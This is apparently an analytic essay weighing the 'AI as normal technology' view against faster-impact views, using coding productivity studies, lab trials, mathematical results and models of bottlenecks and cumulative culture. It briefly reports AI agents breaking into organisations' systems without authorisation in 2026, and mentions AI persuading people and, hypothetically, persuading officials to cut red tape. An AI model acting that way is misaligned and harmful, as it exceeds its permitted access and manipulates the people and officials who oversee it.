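In *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay on which the talk was based, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's impact depends on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to people who lived before farming, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this greater power to knowledge and tools, and count AI among the tools. They accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable, but treat turning capability into power as a separate step, at which people can intervene.

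Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor argued again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They add that a disappointing new model is not evidence for their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep rising rapidly. By the same reasoning, the rise in FrontierMath scores does not count against their view.

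The archaeological record supports the view that tools are important. But brains hardly changed while the tools improved, so the record cannot show what a large change in ability would add.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined, especially between species. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander and his co-authors reply that size isn't well defined either. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide could count as larger or smaller than a person, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than both. This is a good answer where differences are very large, but it doesn't tell us how much power a large difference in intelligence would bring, which is the more important part of the dispute.

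Somebody had to invent the tools, so crediting the tools leaves open what made their invention possible. But later inventors also needed earlier tools, and when ability and tools multiply each other's effects, there is no single way to divide the credit between them.

A more serious difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI systems with people who use AI, so any advance in AI can strengthen both sides. This is reasonable as long as the person contributes something. In chess, Kasparov promoted games between teams of a human and a computer after Deep Blue beat him in 1997, and for some years such teams could beat the strongest programs. But programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds almost nothing.

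Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess, where huge amounts of calculation give machines a decisive advantage. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. There is already some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, though it doesn't test the prediction directly. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and his colleagues reported that GPT-4 was usually more persuasive in debates than humans were when it had a few personal details about the people it was debating. The humans it was compared with were ordinary internet users rather than trained debaters, and changing someone's mind in a debate is different from getting them to act against their own interests. Persuasion is power over people rather than technological power, but it is one way to gain the use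 of other people's tools.

### From written code to used software

Programming offers the best evidence on how much gains in AI ability translate into effects in the world. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It distinguished three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that write and edit code alongside a developer; and agents that work on a task alone. The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

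The table shows activity after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Stage of production | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140 percent, still far more than releases.

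Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose from about mid-2025 in three of them and changed little in the fourth. But total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study also excludes software that companies write for themselves, which may account for some of the benefit of AI coding tools. Developers may adopt an AI coding tool just when they are about to get busier, although the researchers found no such pattern when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

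Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. But programmers are poor judges of how much it helps them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a randomised trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the effect of current ones, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys of how useful people find AI.

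### Profits and laboratory work

Company profits show a similar gap. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 percent reported any effect on operating profit. Profits can understate the gains from AI, however, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass most of the savings on to customers.

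Effects on physical work are even harder to find. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with five in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. So few people completed the series that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

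The study also used models from mid-2025, when the best system could solve only about 5 percent of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models, so it cannot show whether the later rise in scores has made AI more useful in laboratory work.

### Where ability had quick effects

Mathematics is the clearest case of greater ability producing results quickly. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of how points, lines and other shapes can be arranged. Other recent systems have found new proofs for problems that mathematicians had worked on for years. Mathematical libraries and institutions hardly changed over this period, so most of the progress must come from more capable systems and the computing power behind them. So far these results have added to knowledge, and they will add to technological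 power only if somebody uses them to build something.

AI systems have also completed large software projects. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described how 16 copies of its model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, cost about $20,000 in computing fees and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount that in May Google claimed a team of its AI agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. A human team would have needed far longer for either project. But good compilers and operating systems already existed, and Carlini's compiler produced slower programs than the standard one, so most people had no reason to use it.

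In 2026 AI agents also broke into the computer systems of real organisations without authorisation.

In all these cases the systems could do the work entirely on computers. They could also usually find out quickly whether an attempt had succeeded, by checking a proof or running a test. Participants in the wheel experiments also had the advantage of immediate feedback. By contrast, a biologist may wait days to learn whether cells have grown, and a company may need months to learn whether customers want its app.

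### A delay or a limit

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop from code to releases with a weak-link model, in which plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. Each stage combines work from the previous stage with new human effort, such as reviewing the code. A simplified version, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

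Here $Y$ is the output of a stage, $X$ is the work that arrives from the previous stage, and $H$ is human effort at this stage. The exponents correspond to the researchers' estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If everything starts at 1, doubling $X$ alone raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying $X$ by ten raises it by 26 percent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by about the same amount. Doubling both $X$ and $H$ doubles output.

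In the weak-link model, more ability soon stops helping if another factor stays fixed, whereas in the product form, $P = G \times C \times N$, doubling ability always doubles power. The gap between scores and effects could therefore be a delay or a limit, depending on whether $H$ has to remain human. If AI systems learn to review code and test products reliably, the bottleneck moves or disappears.

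Some evidence suggests that better models matter even without better access. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on developers' activity followed the launch dates of major models, and most developers presumably had the same computers and authority just before a launch as just after it.

An AI system's effects also depend heavily on what surrounds the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a language model only generates outputs. Its autonomy, memory and access to resources come from the software and organisation around it, so they cannot be inferred from how general the model is. The coding agents that work alone, for example, cannot release software themselves, however good their code is.

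The two sides also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The figures evidently come from different survey questions. Doctors can also have used a tool at some point without their hospital changing how it works.

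Self-driving cars show why a delay can be long. Narayanan and Kapoor say the cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, so developers could expand their trials only gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months, so no law of nature makes learning this slow, and future AI may need far less data. But a teenager starts with at least 15 years of practice at seeing and moving. Society also demands much less proof of safety from a teenage driver than from a system that will drive thousands of cars.

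Radiology may come closer to showing a limit on what better models can change. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan says that nobody seems to have identified anything radiologists do better than AI that would explain why their numbers keep growing. If he is right, hospitals keep them for other reasons, perhaps because someone has to take responsibility, or because cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them. Better models would not remove the need for a responsible person, though a change in the law might.

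The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to get around many of these obstacles because they face little regulation and are good at using their own models. AI could speed up AI research first, and the resulting systems could then help overcome barriers elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that outside bottlenecks will remain however good the design becomes. Neither side can settle this with present data. Rapid progress inside AI companies would show that capable systems get results where access is easy, which both sides could accept. They disagree about whether sufficiently capable systems could gain access where it is difficult.

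### Copying and shared memory

Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers allow, and every copy has all the skills of the original. In the formula for pooled thinking, $L = 1 + c(N-1)$, this makes it easy to increase $N$, the number of thinkers. Copying does less to increase $c$, the share of the others' thinking that each one can build on, because the others usually can't use what a copy works out during a task unless someone saves it where they can find it.

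Each of Carlini's agents claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared project. The agents also kept notes on their progress in shared files, because every new session began with no memory of the last. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) argues that comparisons of coding agents across projects must account for each project's repository, its shared store of code. It also notes that agents that share infrastructure can act in ways that tests of single agents do not reveal.

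However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 16 attempts vary independently, the best of them is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the attempts correlate at $r$, that advantage shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-r}$$

If the attempts have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the best of 16 is only about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is less than the best of four independent attempts. Carlini's agents had a similar problem when they first tried to compile Linux, because they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He solved it by letting an existing compiler handle most of the files, so each agent could look for faults in a different part.

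Knowledge can also pass from older models to newer ones, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones generated. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues showed that if each generation is trained only on the previous one's output, rare information disappears first and the text eventually becomes nonsense. This resembles the copying loss in Henrich's model of Tasmania. Matthias Gerstgrasser and his colleagues found that developers can avoid this collapse if they keep the original human data and add the new text to it. Developers can also check generated proofs and code and keep only those that work, much as people in the wheel experiments could keep the best arrangement.

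AI systems have several ingredients of cumulative culture, including exact copying, which humans lack. But nearly everything they pass on still came from people. Carlini's agents relied on tests that programmers had written over many years, and used a finished compiler to find their mistakes. People also decide which models to train next and which data to keep.

Researchers could test whether AI systems accumulate knowledge of their own by running chains like those in the wheel experiment. Successive groups of agents, all using the same model, would work on an unfamiliar engineering problem. Some groups would inherit their predecessors' notes and designs, while others would start afresh with as much computing time as the whole chain before them had used. If the groups that inherited this work kept increasing their lead, accumulated knowledge would have to be the cause, because the model's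 ability would have stayed the same.
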